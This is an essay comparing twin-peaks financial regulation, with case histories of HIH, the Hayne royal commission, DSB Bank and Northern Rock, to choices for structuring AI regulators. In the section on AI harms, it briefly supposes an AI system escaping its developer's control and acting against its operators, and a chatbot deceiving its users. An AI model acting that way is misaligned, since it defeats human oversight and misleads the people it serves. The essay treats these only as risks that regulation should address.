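# Twin-peaks financial regulation as a model for AI oversight: one regulator or two for catastrophic and everyday harms

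## What twin peaks means and what it could mean for AI

Twin peaks is a design for financial regulation that divides the work between two agencies. One checks that banks, insurers and other financial firms are sound enough to pay what they owe, and the other checks how they treat customers and behave in markets. Australia adopted the design first, in 1998, and countries including the Netherlands, Britain and South Africa have followed. Legislators now face a similar choice between one agency and two for artificial intelligence, because the harms they fear range from rare disasters, such as a mass killing with a weapon that AI helped build, to everyday ones, such as a biased hiring decision. Countries have more than twenty-five years of experience with that choice in finance, but very little in AI.

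### One bank, two ways to fail

A bank that accepts deposits, lends on mortgages and sells investment products is subject to two kinds of regulation. Prudential regulation aims to keep the bank solvent and able to pay. Regulators set a minimum level of capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything) and send examiners to review the bank's loans. Conduct regulation covers how the bank treats customers and behaves in markets, such as whether an adviser disclosed her commission, whether a product suited the pensioner who bought it, and whether traders used inside information.

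A bank can be financially sound and still treat its customers badly, or the reverse. If it charges a hidden fee on a million accounts and retains the profit, its capital grows and it looks healthier on prudential measures. A bank that explains every charge may still have lent half its money to property developers in a single city and could fail after one bad year.

The failure of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 led to a large dispute over banks' conduct in Hong Kong. Some 43,700 local investors had bought Lehman-linked products through 16 banks and faced a total loss of about HK$20 billion, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Evolution of financial regulatory regime in the United Kingdom* (2023). They lodged more than 21,000 complaints, many alleging that banks had sold risky products to ordinary savers. Eligible investors eventually got back 86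 to 98 per cent of their money. Hong Kong's financial system came through the same months without serious disruption, so a prudential regulator looking only at its own indicators would have seen little wrong.

Systemic risk is a third idea. In finance, it is the danger that failures spread and stop the financial system from working. *The structure of Financial Supervision* (2008), a study by the Group of Thirty, a private body of central bankers and financiers, traces it to the breakdown of one or more key components, such as large firms or the systems that settle payments. If the bank in the example fails, the banks that lent to it take losses, depositors at similar banks start to withdraw, and sound businesses find that they cannot borrow. Supervisors who examine one bank at a time can miss this. After the 2008 crisis, many governments therefore added macroprudential policy, which aims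 at risks that build up across many firms at once (Calvo, Crisanto and colleagues, *Financial supervisory architecture*, 2018). The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can occur without one company's failure bringing down another.

### Four ways to divide the work

The usual classification of regulators comes from the Group of Thirty, which reviewed 17 jurisdictions and sorted 16 of them into four designs.

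| Design | What decides which agency is responsible | Jurisdictions, as the Group of Thirty placed them in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | The firm's legal status: bank, broker or insurer | China, Hong Kong, Mexico |
| Functional | The type of business, whichever firm does it | Brazil, France, Italy, Spain |
| Integrated | No division: one agency has all sectors and both goals | Canada, Germany, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
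| Twin peaks | The goal: soundness or conduct | Australia, the Netherlands |

The United States was the exception, a mixture of the institutional and functional designs with a layer of state agencies on top.

Suppose a bank sells a customer an investment policy with life insurance attached. Under the institutional design, the banking regulator oversees the sale because the seller is a bank, while an insurance company offering the same policy answers to a different regulator, perhaps under different rules. Under the functional design, the insurance regulator oversees the policy whoever sells it, which works as long as everyone agrees that the product is insurance. An integrated regulator doesn't have to settle that question, because it oversees both the reserves behind the policy and the sales pitch. Under twin peaks, the prudential agency checks whether the issuer can pay a claim thirty years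 from now, and the conduct agency checks whether the customer understood what she signed.

Hong Kong's trouble in 2008 came from its institutional design. The Monetary Authority, which regulated banks, supervised their sales of securities using rules that the Securities and Futures Commission had written. After 106 hearings, a legislative subcommittee concluded that this arrangement was "largely ineffective" and that a single regulator should have the power to regulate those sales.

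These categories are rougher than the table suggests. The Group of Thirty conceded that a pure example of any of them may not exist. Carmassi, Gati and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated supervision as a pillar of European capital markets*, argue that no country has ever applied the functional design, because a separate supervisor for every activity would require too many authorities. That contradicts the older list, though the disagreement seems to be mostly about how strictly to define "functional". China's system has also changed. It merged its banking and insurance regulators in 2018, and Bruegel (2023), a Brussels research institute, found that the system no longer corresponds exactly to any textbook type.

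Calvo and colleagues, who surveyed supervisors in 2017 for an institute of the Bank for International Settlements, avoid the problem by combining the institutional and functional designs into one "sectoral" group. Of the 79 jurisdictions they classified, 39 were sectoral, 23 integrated and 8 twin peaks. The remaining 9, including France and Italy, had what they called a Two Agency model, in which one agency pursues both goals for banks and insurers while another oversees securities firms and markets. This model is easy to mistake for twin peaks, and the difference matters for AI too, because a law can set up two agencies but divide their work by product or industry, leaving each responsible for both kinds of harm.

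Twin peaks is thus a minority choice. The Group of Thirty, for its part, found that "no one model has proven unambiguously superior".

### What Taylor proposed

Michael Taylor, a British academic who had worked at the Bank of England, proposed the design in *Twin Peaks: A Regulatory Structure for the New Century*, published in December 1995. The name plays on David Lynch's television series, according to BusinessLIVE's *Twin Peaks is titillating SA banks and financial markets* (2018). According to Taylor in *Regulatory Reform After the Financial Crisis*, academics and officials before his 1995 paper had treated the structure of regulation as a secondary matter, if they noticed it at all.

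Taylor argued that Britain's regulatory agencies no longer matched the firms they supervised. Their responsibilities followed the old distinctions between banking, securities and insurance. *Redrawing the regulatory map* (Taylor, 1997) argued that a decade of market change had made those boundaries obsolete, and *The Search for a New Regulatory Paradigm* (Taylor, 1998) traced the underlying assumptions back to the 1930s. When a conglomerate owns a bank, an insurer and a fund manager, three regulators each examine one part of it and none sees the whole firm. The same product also falls under different rules depending on which subsidiary sells it, so the group can sell it through whichever subsidiary has the lightest rules.

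On its own, though, that argument supports one big regulator at least as well as it supports two. Britain drew that conclusion, and Taylor (2009), in *The Road From "Twin Peaks" – And The Way Back*, looks back at how the country chose a single authority over his model. The case for two agencies also depends on the goals being in tension with each other.

Taylor gave two reasons for it, one of which was that the two jobs need different skills. Prudential supervisors judge balance sheets and, according to the Group of Thirty, tend to work by persuasion, while conduct regulation focuses on disclosure, suitability and fair dealing. Someone who is good at persuading a bank to hold more capital may be bad at investigating its sales force. Calvo and colleagues likewise write that the two jobs generally call for different mindsets and skills.

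The other reason for having two regulators was that their duties can conflict. A bank that is running short of cash would like to keep that private while it arranges a loan, because publicity could start a run that makes it fail. Investors about to buy its shares would want to know immediately. A prudential supervisor will tend to favour silence and a conduct regulator disclosure, both for good reasons. Calvo and colleagues also cite an argument by Dirk Schoenmaker and Nicolas Véron that in a crisis officials overlook doubtful sales practices that bring a weak bank some profit, and in good years they neglect prudential concerns. If one agency has both duties, it settles the conflict internally, and outsiders may never learn that there was a choice.

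Taylor proposed a Financial Stability Commission and a Consumer Protection Commission. The stability body would supervise the soundness of banks, insurers and fund managers and vet their senior managers, as The Independent's *Regulators back Taylor's twin-peaks theory* reported when he published a follow-up paper. The consumer body would ensure that firms treated retail customers fairly, and would detect and prosecute insider dealing and market manipulation. Two heads of self-regulatory organisations, the industry-funded private bodies that then wrote and enforced binding rules under a government agency's supervision, spoke in favour, and one accepted that the reform would break up his own organisation. A regulatory source objected to the accompanying split between wholesale and retail business because merchant banks worked mainly in wholesale markets but also sold funds to the public, so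 the new boundary would create doubtful cases of its own.

It is less clear how the two agencies should settle a disagreement. Schmulow (2016), in *Twin Peaks*, describes the model as two equally important regulators with no lead regulator, each single-mindedly pursuing its own remit. The Group of Thirty expected the prudential side to prevail when the goals conflict, because soundness is closely tied to financial stability. A legal tie-break rule can specify in advance which regulator prevails, but it makes the two less equal.

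There is also a serious objection to treating the goals as separable at all. Schmulow, who favours twin peaks, points out that misconduct in American mortgage lending grew into a worldwide financial crisis. Calvo and colleagues list, among the benefits of keeping both duties in one place, that consumer complaints can signal deeper weaknesses, including prudential ones. Both points make conduct regulation more important, and the second makes it risky to house the complaints in one building and the balance sheets in another. (Economists have put the trade-off into formal models.)

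### Older than the crisis

Twin peaks predates the 2008 crisis, although Britain and South Africa adopted it afterwards. Five of the eight twin-peaks jurisdictions in the survey by Calvo and colleagues had the design before the crisis began.

Australia adopted twin peaks after the Wallis Inquiry, a government review of its financial system, reported in March 1997. Its two agencies, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, date from 1998, though Calvo and colleagues give 1997, apparently counting from the inquiry. The Netherlands began moving to the model in 2002. Britain, which had put everything under a single regulator in December 2001, switched in April 2013. South Africa's law took effect on 1 April 2018. *A jurisdictional comparison of the twin peaks model of financial regulation* also lists Belgium and New Zealand as adopters.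 Jamaica has been preparing to adopt the model since a brokerage there reported in January 2023 that almost $20 million had been stolen from client accounts (Margulies, *Financial regulators*).

The crisis raised the model's profile because Australia, which used it, came out largely unharmed. Schmulow thinks it unclear how much of this was due to the regulators and how much to luck and good fiscal policy, and he notes that the Netherlands also had twin peaks and fared poorly.

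Four of the eight jurisdictions that have adopted twin peaks place the prudential agency inside the central bank, and the other four keep it outside. Australia keeps it outside, and its central bank is separately responsible for the stability of the whole financial system, so Schmulow suggests that "Triple Peak" would be the more accurate name.

### Two kinds of AI harm

Catastrophic AI harm is rare harm on a very large scale. A model might give a small group the instructions it lacked for making a working biological weapon, or a developer might lose control of an AI system that keeps acting against its operators' wishes. Concern about such events centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Everyday AI harm falls on individuals or groups in ordinary use. A screening program might mark down job applicants from one ethnic group, or a chatbot might tell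 a patient to stop taking a medicine she needs.

As with the bank, a company can manage one risk and neglect the other. It may guard its best model closely against weapons requests but sell a hiring tool that discriminates, or it may run a polite and accurate chatbot but leave the underlying model poorly protected against theft. The parallel is loose in one respect, because a bank endangers others chiefly by going bust, whereas an AI developer could cause a catastrophe while financially healthy.

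Taylor's two arguments apply reasonably well to AI. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen requires biologists, security specialists and access to the model before release. Finding discrimination in a hiring tool requires statisticians, employment lawyers and records of real decisions. The goals can also conflict. A safety regulator may want developers to store and search conversations to catch a user seeking help with a weapon, while a privacy regulator will want them to keep as little as possible.

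A government has roughly three options. It can create a single AI regulator for both catastrophic and everyday harms, create a separate regulator for each, or keep its existing regulators for medicine, employment, finance and privacy and add a coordinator. The third option resembles the sectoral design in finance and is the cheapest to set up, but it also leaves the most room for jurisdictional gaps, where each agency believes a matter is another's responsibility or no agency has the power to handle it.

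Any of these can go wrong in at least five ways, and each way is something to check for in both the finance and AI cases.

1. Neglect of one goal. An agency with two duties may let one of them wither, usually the one that is out of the news. Catastrophic harm is exposed to this because years can pass without an event, and everyday harm because each case is small.
2. Conflict between goals. When the two pull apart, who decides, by what rule, and does anyone outside find out?
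3. Information lost between agencies. Complaints about a chatbot that deceives its users may be early evidence of a more dangerous fault in the model beneath it, but only if they reach the people who test that model.
4. Capture by industry. Regulators can come to see matters as the firms do, through lobbying, through the exchange of staff, or because the firms hold most of the knowledge. A handful of companies build the frontier models and employ many of the people able to examine them.
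5. Survival under hostile governments. A later administration may want a regulator gone, and it can repeal the law, cut the budget or appoint a head who does not believe in the work. An agency with a single purpose offers a clear target, whereas inside a merged agency a minister can wind down one half without abolishing anything.

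## Australia and the Netherlands: the first two-regulator systems

Australia's two regulators came out of the Wallis Inquiry, a committee under the businessman Stan Wallis that the federal government set up in May 1996. The committee identified four reasons to regulate finance: to keep competition alive, to police markets and protect consumers, to make firms keep their financial promises, and to keep the whole system stable. It wanted an agency for each. Australia already had a competition regulator and a central bank, so two more agencies were needed. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) would oversee firms' financial promises, and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) would police markets and protect consumers. The government accepted almost all of the recommendations in September 1997, according to *The Wallis Inquiry*, an assessment of the report.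 Both agencies opened on 1 July 1998, and the Treasurer, Peter Costello, promised "more efficiency, less overlap, less cost" in his *Address on the Launch of the New Corporate and Financial Regulatory Framework* (1998).

APRA supervises banks, insurers and superannuation funds, which hold the retirement savings that employers must pay in for their staff. It took over work previously done by several agencies, including the central bank. ASIC is responsible for company law, fair markets and consumer protection across deposits, insurance, superannuation, investments and advice. In the *Final Report* of a later inquiry into the industry, Hayne (2019) noted that Wallis had meant ASIC to protect consumers mainly through disclosure, on the theory that customers who received honest documents could mostly look after themselves. The central bank, the Reserve Bank of Australia, kept monetary policy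 and the payments system. It also kept a duty to protect financial stability, though, in its own words, "at one remove" from the banks it used to supervise.

Wallis wanted the two new agencies to operate separately but work closely together where necessary. They would discuss shared concerns in a Council of Financial Regulators, chaired by the central bank's governor, which would have no powers of its own. As late as 2019, the law allowed ASIC to give APRA confidential information, and allowed APRA to do the same for ASIC if APRA was satisfied that it would help, but it did not require either agency to volunteer anything. Parliament has since changed that, for reasons dating back to APRA's third year.

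### HIH

HIH, Australia's second-largest insurer, collapsed on 15 March 2001. InsuranceNewsNet's *Lessons From HIH Collapse Helped Australia's Insurers Through Current Financial* puts the lowest estimate of the shortfall in its accounts at A$3.6 billion, and Insurance Journal's *HIH Report Cites Mismanagement as Cause of Collapse* (2003) puts its liabilities at around A$5.3 billion. The government appointed a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, under Justice Neville Owen. According to the Treasurer's summary in the Australian Treasury's *Report of the HIH Royal Commission* (2003), Owen's main finding was that HIH had not set aside enough money for future claims, essentially because of mismanagement.

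Prudential supervisors exist to catch that kind of failing. ANZSOG's case study *Australian Prudential Regulation Authority* (2005) reports Owen's conclusion that APRA could not have prevented the collapse but had failed to see how serious the position was and had responded too slowly. A single regulator might well have made the same mistake, so the finding alone is little evidence for or against dividing regulation between two agencies.

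Owen found that from the middle of 1998 APRA and ASIC had overlapping and poorly defined roles in relation to financial firms. APRA passed too little information to ASIC, which therefore knew less about HIH than it should have. One ASIC employee told the commission that the law did restrict what APRA could share, but that APRA read the restrictions conservatively. The committee that was supposed to coordinate the two agencies regularly debated the matter.

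In Hayne's account, an ASIC representative sat on APRA's board, and staff at both agencies assumed that the necessary information was passing between them at that level. The seat was meant to keep information from being lost, but it gave staff below board level a reason not to contact each other directly. According to the Australian Treasury, the government replaced the board with a small group of full-time members from 1 July 2003 and referred 56 possible breaches of the law to the relevant agencies, with A$42 million to investigate and prosecute them.

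APRA's new leaders soon faced another test: getting a bank to fix a problem that examiners had already found. On a routine visit in August 2002, APRA's examiners had found a problem at National Australia Bank, one of the country's largest, and warned the board. When they returned a year later, according to ANZSOG, the managers still seemed slow to act.

### Did the design carry Australia through 2008?

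No large Australian bank failed in the 2008 crisis. Admirers of twin peaks often give the design some of the credit, but Australia also had several other advantages that would have helped under any arrangement of regulators.

Australia's most obvious advantage was its exports. China kept buying Australian iron ore and coal, and Chinese stimulus spending soon increased the demand, so most Australian borrowers kept their jobs and went on paying their mortgages. The federal government had almost no net debt and could spend heavily. The central bank cut interest rates from 7.25 per cent to 3 per cent in about seven months.

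Australian mortgages were also safer to begin with. Loans to people with poor credit records made up about one per cent of the market, a small fraction of the American share, and a borrower who gave up a house generally still owed the debt. APRA was partly responsible, since it had made banks hold more capital against loans to people who offered little proof of income. But any competent prudential supervisor could have made that rule, whether or not it also handled complaints about advisers.

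In October 2008 the Australian government also guaranteed bank deposits and, for a fee, banks' wholesale borrowing. Australian banks relied heavily on foreign lenders, and wholesale markets had largely closed to borrowers without government backing. It is hard to know how the banks would have fared without the guarantee, which seriously weakens their survival as evidence of good supervision.

Australia forbids its four largest banks to merge with one another, a policy known as "four pillars". Supporters argue that it removed the threat of takeover by a rival, which reduced the pressure to chase risky profits. If they are right, Australia benefited from rejecting the Wallis committee's recommendation to drop the merger ban. The ban then covered six institutions, and the government kept it for the four banks.

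Comparison with other countries doesn't rescue the claim either. Canada, which the Group of Thirty classed as an integrated system, came through without a bank failure. The Netherlands had twin peaks, and in October 2008 its government paid €16.8 billion for the Dutch businesses of Fortis, including its share of the bank ABN AMRO, and put €10 billion into ING. (The statistical studies cover more countries and come later.)

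The strongest evidence for APRA concerns insurers. After HIH collapsed, APRA began to supervise each insurance group as one economic entity, with capital and governance rules for the whole group as well as for each company in it. InsuranceNewsNet credits the lessons of HIH with helping Australian insurers through the crisis. This suggests that APRA learned from the collapse, but it is weak evidence for the two-regulator design.

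The conduct regulator fared worse in the crisis. Storm Financial, a Queensland advice firm, collapsed in early 2009 after persuading many clients, some of them retired, to borrow against their homes and buy shares. The banks that lent the money stayed solvent, so judging twin peaks only by whether banks survived misses the harm to these clients.

### The Hayne royal commission

A royal commission into the industry revealed the full extent of the conduct problems. The government appointed Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, to lead it in December 2017, and he reported on 1 February 2019. Some institutions had charged customers for financial advice they never received, and others had sold borrowers insurance they could never have claimed on. National Australia Bank and its superannuation trustee alone were likely to repay more than A$100 million in fees. By the end of 2022, six of the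 largest institutions had paid or offered about A$4.7 billion in compensation for fees for no service and bad advice, according to ASIC.

Hayne found that almost all of this conduct contravened existing norms and that the worst of it broke existing laws. ASIC was responsible for enforcing the law and mostly had the legal basis to act, but too often it had not done so or had done so ineffectively. When a firm misbehaved, ASIC seemed to start by asking, "How can this be resolved by agreement?" Hayne objected that firms are not a regulator's clients, and that an agency that always prefers to negotiate makes itself easy to capture. He also thought ASIC paid too little attention to whether a firm's repayments came close to what it had gained. ASIC agreed to start instead by asking why it should not litigate.

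Australia's experience is a problem for Taylor's argument that prudential and conduct regulation belong in separate agencies because they require different skills. Australia gave conduct regulation to its own agency, ASIC, with its own staff and statute, but over twenty years ASIC came to rely on persuasion, as prudential supervisors typically do. Separation protected ASIC's mandate from prudential officials, but it did not stop ASIC from developing the habits that come from dealing with large, well-advised firms every day.

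Hayne nevertheless recommended keeping the design. He considered moving some of ASIC's consumer work to the general competition and consumer regulator, because ASIC's remit had become very large. ASIC administered 11 pieces of legislation, and the main one, the Corporations Act, had grown by 178 per cent since 1981. He decided against the move because he thought it would leave just as much work to do, lose the agencies experienced staff and create a period of uncertainty for firms. He accepted the Treasury's view that a broad remit is manageable with good leadership and enough money, and concluded that ASIC's enforcement culture should change instead. Pamela Hanrahan, a professor and former ASIC regional commissioner, called this "doubling-down on the existing regulatory architecture" in UNSW's *Banks given a decade of work to change their culture and governance* (2019). The University of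 Sydney (2019) pointed out that suing more often would take far more money and staff than ASIC had.

Hayne's argument is persuasive for Australia in 2019, since no reorganisation of the agencies would have made them less timid about enforcing the law. It is weaker for a country choosing a design from scratch, because avoiding disruption is a reason to keep whatever system a country already has. Hayne would have had much the same reason to keep a single regulator if Australia had already had one.

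### The gap in superannuation

Hayne's clearest example of a jurisdictional gap was superannuation. A fund's trustee promises to manage members' money in their best interests but generally doesn't promise a particular result, so the fund can stay solvent while the trustee serves its members badly. By law, APRA oversaw most of the trustee's duties and ASIC oversaw little beyond disclosure. As a prudential regulator, APRA did not naturally read those duties with consumer protection in mind. If a trustee harmed a member in some way other than poor disclosure, Hayne wrote, "the prospect of regulatory action is slight".

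APRA's chairman, Wayne Byres, explained the reason to the commission. If APRA were taking a lot of enforcement action, he said, he would probably have to conclude that it was a poor supervisor, because it should be heading off problems earlier. That reasoning makes sense for a bank's capital, where a public prosecution may frighten depositors, but much less sense for a trustee that has already overcharged its members.

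Hayne proposed giving ASIC the power to enforce trustees' duties wherever a breach could harm a consumer, while APRA kept its own powers over the same provisions. He wanted a similar arrangement for the rules that make senior bankers personally accountable, with each agency enforcing them within its own remit. Both changes would add overlap to a design that Costello had promoted as reducing it. I would not call that a retreat, since the overlap would at least let two agencies act on breaches that neither had been willing to pursue.

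The rules on sharing information also changed. In their 2010 joint memorandum, each agency promised only to "endeavour to consult" the other. Hayne wanted each to have a legal duty to cooperate, share as much information as practicable, and tell the other when it believed a breach within the other's remit might have occurred. The threshold for telling the other agency was deliberately low, so that neither had to prove a breach before mentioning it. He also suggested a shared database, on the principle that the regulators should own information jointly. Parliament enacted the duty to cooperate and share in December 2020, more than seventeen years after Owen had asked for clear protocols.

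### Shield and First Guardian

Hayne's last recommendation on the regulators was to create a permanent body to review them both. An earlier inquiry had proposed one in 2014, but the government had rejected the idea. This time Parliament agreed, and the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority began work in 2021. In its first review, in 2022, the authority judged ASIC generally effective and capable in the areas it examined. The government later lengthened the interval between reviews from two years to five.

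A Senate committee led by the opposition senator Andrew Bragg was much harsher in July 2024. It concluded that ASIC had comprehensively failed as an enforcer and recommended splitting it into a companies regulator and a separate financial conduct authority. This would keep the twin-peaks model, since prudential and conduct regulation would remain separate. The committee saw ASIC's remit as itself the problem, a view Hayne had rejected.

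By then two investment funds were in trouble. ASIC stopped new sales of the Shield Master Fund in February 2024, and the First Guardian Master Fund froze withdrawals that May. About 11,000 people had put more than A$1 billion into the two, most of it retirement savings. Many first got a call from a telemarketer offering to check their superannuation. The telemarketer passed them to a financial adviser, who moved their savings to a superannuation platform that offered one of the funds.

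ASIC and APRA each oversaw part of that chain. ASIC licensed the advisers and the funds' operators, and people unhappy about a sales call would complain to ASIC if they complained at all. APRA supervised the trustees of the platforms, whose records would show large sums flowing from many ordinary savers into a little-known fund. The complaints or the inflows alone could have an innocent explanation, but the two together would have been much harder to explain away. The law already required the agencies to share information, but such a duty works only once someone at one agency finds a fact odd enough to pass on.

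The post-Hayne changes did make a difference afterwards. ASIC pursued the trustees as well as the people who ran and sold the funds. In September 2025 Macquarie, whose platform had offered Shield, agreed to pay its affected members about A$321 million, and in December Netwealth agreed to pay First Guardian investors about A$101 million.

### DSB Bank

The Dutch gave prudential supervision to their central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), and conduct supervision to the Autoriteit Financiële Markten (AFM). DSB Bank was much smaller than Fortis or ING, but its failure in October 2009 tested the two regulators more directly, because bad treatment of customers helped bring it down. The main account is Commissie van Onderzoek DSB Bank (2010), the report of an independent commission led by the law professor Michiel Scheltema.

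Dirk Scheringa, a former policeman, had built the business from a loan brokerage. It lent at competitive rates and made its profit on the insurance it sold alongside the loans. Customers typically paid for years of cover in one upfront sum, and the commissions hidden in it were high to very high. High commissions were legal at the time. Some of the policies were not in the customer's interest, and some customers borrowed more than they could afford.

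The AFM warned the public in 2002 about lenders that tied insurance to credit, but under the consumer credit law at the time it had no investigative powers and could only report offences by intermediaries to the fiscal police. In 2006 a new law gave it much more authority but exempted payment protection insurance, which was central to DSB's profits, from the rules on advice until July 2008.

DNB granted a banking licence to a reorganised and much larger DSB at the end of 2005. The bank was profitable and met every financial requirement. But Scheringa, who had no banking experience, was both chairman and, indirectly, the sole shareholder, and he could dismiss the people who were meant to check him.

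By 2006 DSB's managers had recognised that the business could not last, because criticism was growing and the rules were tightening, but they changed it too slowly. When the credit crisis closed the market in which DSB sold on its loans, the bank turned to savings accounts, so it was funding long-term loans with money that customers could withdraw at once. It also lent heavily to Scheringa's holding company, which paid for his sports and museum ventures. When DNB refused to let the bank buy some brokerages, the holding company borrowed money from the bank and bought them.

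Customers' claims then grew during 2009. Towards the summer DSB expected compensation to cost around €1 million, but soon afterwards its own estimates were approaching €100 million. Other banks feared the cost would be far higher. The conduct problem had created a shortfall of unknown size in DSB's balance sheet, just as the bank stopped selling the policies that had produced its profits.

On 1 October Pieter Lakeman, who campaigned for aggrieved customers, called on savers to withdraw their money from DSB, and many did. DNB announced that DSB met its solvency and liquidity requirements. Four days later DNB cut the borrowing value of the assets that DSB could pledge for central bank funding from €1.875 billion to €1 billion, while offering up to €400 million in emergency loans. DNB did not tell the banks then working on a rescue, and for days they couldn't understand why DSB's cash position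 had suddenly worsened.

Those banks offered a plan on 10 October that needed state capital and a state guarantee for €5 billion in bonds. The finance minister refused, and the Scheltema commission thought his refusal was justified. The next evening, DNB asked a court to put DSB under emergency administration. The court rejected the request, the story reached the newspapers by morning, and customers again withdrew large sums. A second request succeeded on 12 October, and the court declared the bank bankrupt a week later.

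Scheltema's commission criticised DNB most. It found that DNB should have refused the licence until DSB fixed its governance, and that after granting it, DNB mostly understood what was happening but did not intervene forcefully enough. For example, DNB planned to install an administrator behind the scenes but dropped the idea when DSB hired Gerrit Zalm, a former finance minister, as its finance director. Scheltema told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, much the same.

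The commission was less critical of the AFM. It found the AFM's supervision generally adequate given its powers, but criticised its habit of studying the whole market before acting against an obvious offender. For instance, the AFM found that DSB was advertising misleadingly low interest rates but held back while it looked at competitors, and DSB went bankrupt before it acted. Some of the delay was due to limited capacity, because the number of firms under AFM supervision had jumped from 1,700 in 2005 to 13,500 in 2006.

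The commission concluded that DNB and the AFM cooperated to the standard required after an awkward start, though they were not great admirers of each other and saw their own parts in DSB's downfall differently. They soon disagreed in public over Zalm's conduct at DSB. After both reviewed it, DNB found nothing wrong, but the AFM found that he had not been careful enough, according to DutchNews' *AFM report on Zalm too limited* (2010). DNB's view prevailed because it was the licensing and therefore the leading supervisor, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de minister van Financiën* (2010). Inside a merged agency, the same disagreement would have been private, and the public would have learned only the result.

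### Neglect and lost information

The Wallis committee had warned that when one agency has both jobs, consumer protection tends to become subservient to prudential aims. Australia and the Netherlands both avoided that danger but still left customers poorly protected for years. ASIC had most of the powers it needed but used them too gently. The AFM was willing to act before it had the means. Having a separate agency did produce an early public warning in the Dutch case, but the AFM could not make DNB act on it, and DNB licensed the enlarged bank three years later.

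HIH and DSB involved different information problems, which need different remedies. With HIH, one regulator had facts that the other lacked, a problem that a legal duty to share information addresses fairly directly. With DSB, both regulators broadly knew that the bank was in trouble, but it was hard to get either to act when the other's knowledge had implications for its own work.

DSB's subordinated deposits show how that happens. These savings accounts paid extra interest because savers would be repaid after other creditors if the bank failed, and from at least January 2008 the bank's website said that the deposit guarantee did not cover them. DNB had placed DSB under closer supervision in 2007, and the AFM knew this. DNB therefore understood how real the risk to these savers was, while the AFM had the power to decide how clearly DSB had to explain it. DNB did not ask the AFM to examine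 the wording, and the AFM did not do so until late 2008, when it made DSB spell out what would happen in a bankruptcy. The AFM told the Scheltema commission that it had waited because the website had always described the product's features correctly.

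## Britain: from one financial regulator to two

Britain has tried both designs. Australia and the Netherlands had two regulators throughout the years that tested them, so nobody can tell how a single agency would have handled the same banks. In Britain, one agency, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), handled prudential and conduct regulation for the whole industry from 2001, until Parliament divided the work between two agencies in April 2013. A financial crisis in between changed how regulators everywhere behaved, so the comparison isn't clean, but the country, most of the firms and many of the officials stayed the same.

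### The Financial Services Authority

Gordon Brown announced the merger in May 1997, within weeks of becoming finance minister. The FSA absorbed nine bodies, including the banking supervisors at the Bank of England. Parliament gave it four objectives: to maintain confidence in the financial system, to promote public understanding of it, to protect consumers and to reduce financial crime. None mentioned the soundness of banks, although the first and third implied it. The Bank of England kept a general responsibility for financial stability, and the Treasury handled legislation and public money. Together with the FSA, they became known as the Tripartite authorities.

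The FSA had too many firms to watch them all closely, so it graded each by how likely it was to get into trouble and how much harm that would do. Panels reviewed the risks at large firms every two or three years. After a review, supervisors normally gave the firm a risk mitigation programme, which was a list of things to fix. Between reviews, they kept in touch through what the FSA called "close and continuous" meetings.

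### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a former building society based in Newcastle, was Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender by 2007. Most banks fund their mortgages largely with savers' deposits, but Northern Rock raised about three quarters of its money in wholesale markets, by borrowing from other institutions and selling bonds backed by its mortgages. This let it grow much faster than its branches could collect deposits. Lending in those markets all but stopped on 9 August 2007, and the bank could not replace its borrowings as they came due. On 13 September the BBC reported that the Bank of England was arranging emergency support, and the next morning customers queued to withdraw their savings. The run stopped only after the government promised on 17 September to guarantee the deposits. The government nationalised the bank the following February.

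The 2007 run on Northern Rock was the first on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times, according to the *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, which MPs published in January 2008. The MPs held the bank's directors chiefly responsible because their "reckless business model" depended too much on wholesale funding. They also concluded that the Financial Services Authority (FSA) had "systematically failed" in its duty to ensure that the bank did not endanger the wider financial system.

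The FSA's internal auditors reached much the same view after examining its supervision of the bank from January 2005 to August 2007. The FSA published a summary of their review in March 2008. The auditors found that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers on how vulnerable its business model was to changing markets, and that the supervisors' own managers had not checked the quality of their work. The FSA also had too few people working on the bank and made poor use of the information it held.

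Moore (2008) reports in *The blame game* that supervisors held eight close and continuous meetings with Northern Rock in more than two and a half years. There were none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007, and five of the eight took place on a single day. Over the same months of 2007, the five largest retail banks averaged 43 such meetings each. Northern Rock was the only "high impact" firm without a risk mitigation programme. Until June 2006 it answered to a department that mainly supervised insurers, and then to a team whose only other major firm was an insurance group. Supervisors grouped it with other deposit-taking banks in February 2007, six months before the markets closed.

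The FSA did not require supervisors to give its risk panels any developed financial analysis, so a panel could not easily see how far Northern Rock's funding differed from that of its competitors. About eighteen months before the run, a panel decided the bank deserved the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between its major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008).

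Better supervision might not have saved Northern Rock. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, accepted that the supervision had fallen below an acceptable standard but said it was "impossible to judge" whether that had affected the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). An alert supervisor in 2005 would have had to persuade a profitable, law-abiding bank to slow its rapid growth because of a market closure that hardly anyone expected.

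### Crowding out or a light touch

There are two main explanations for what went wrong. One is that conduct work crowded out prudential work, which would be a reason to separate them. The other is that officials and ministers believed in light supervision, in which case a separate prudential agency would probably have made the same mistakes.

The FSA's own statements support the crowding-out explanation. Its chairman, Adair Turner, wrote in *The Turner Review* (March 2009) that the balance between conduct and prudential work "now appears biased towards the former", at least in banking. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2009) also criticised the FSA for concentrating on conduct and neglecting the soundness of individual banks. The FSA later investigated its supervision of Royal Bank of Scotland, a far larger bank that the government rescued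 in October 2008. According to its chairman's summary in MPA's *Treasury Committee forces FSA report into RBS failure*, the FSA had again focused too much on conduct.

Turner gave much more space to the beliefs behind the FSA's work, though. Officials had assumed that markets mostly corrected themselves and that a bank's directors understood its risks better than any regulator could. Supervisors therefore checked whether a bank had the right committees and reporting procedures, and seldom challenged its strategy. When they vetted senior staff, they looked for past dishonesty and largely let the bank judge technical skill.

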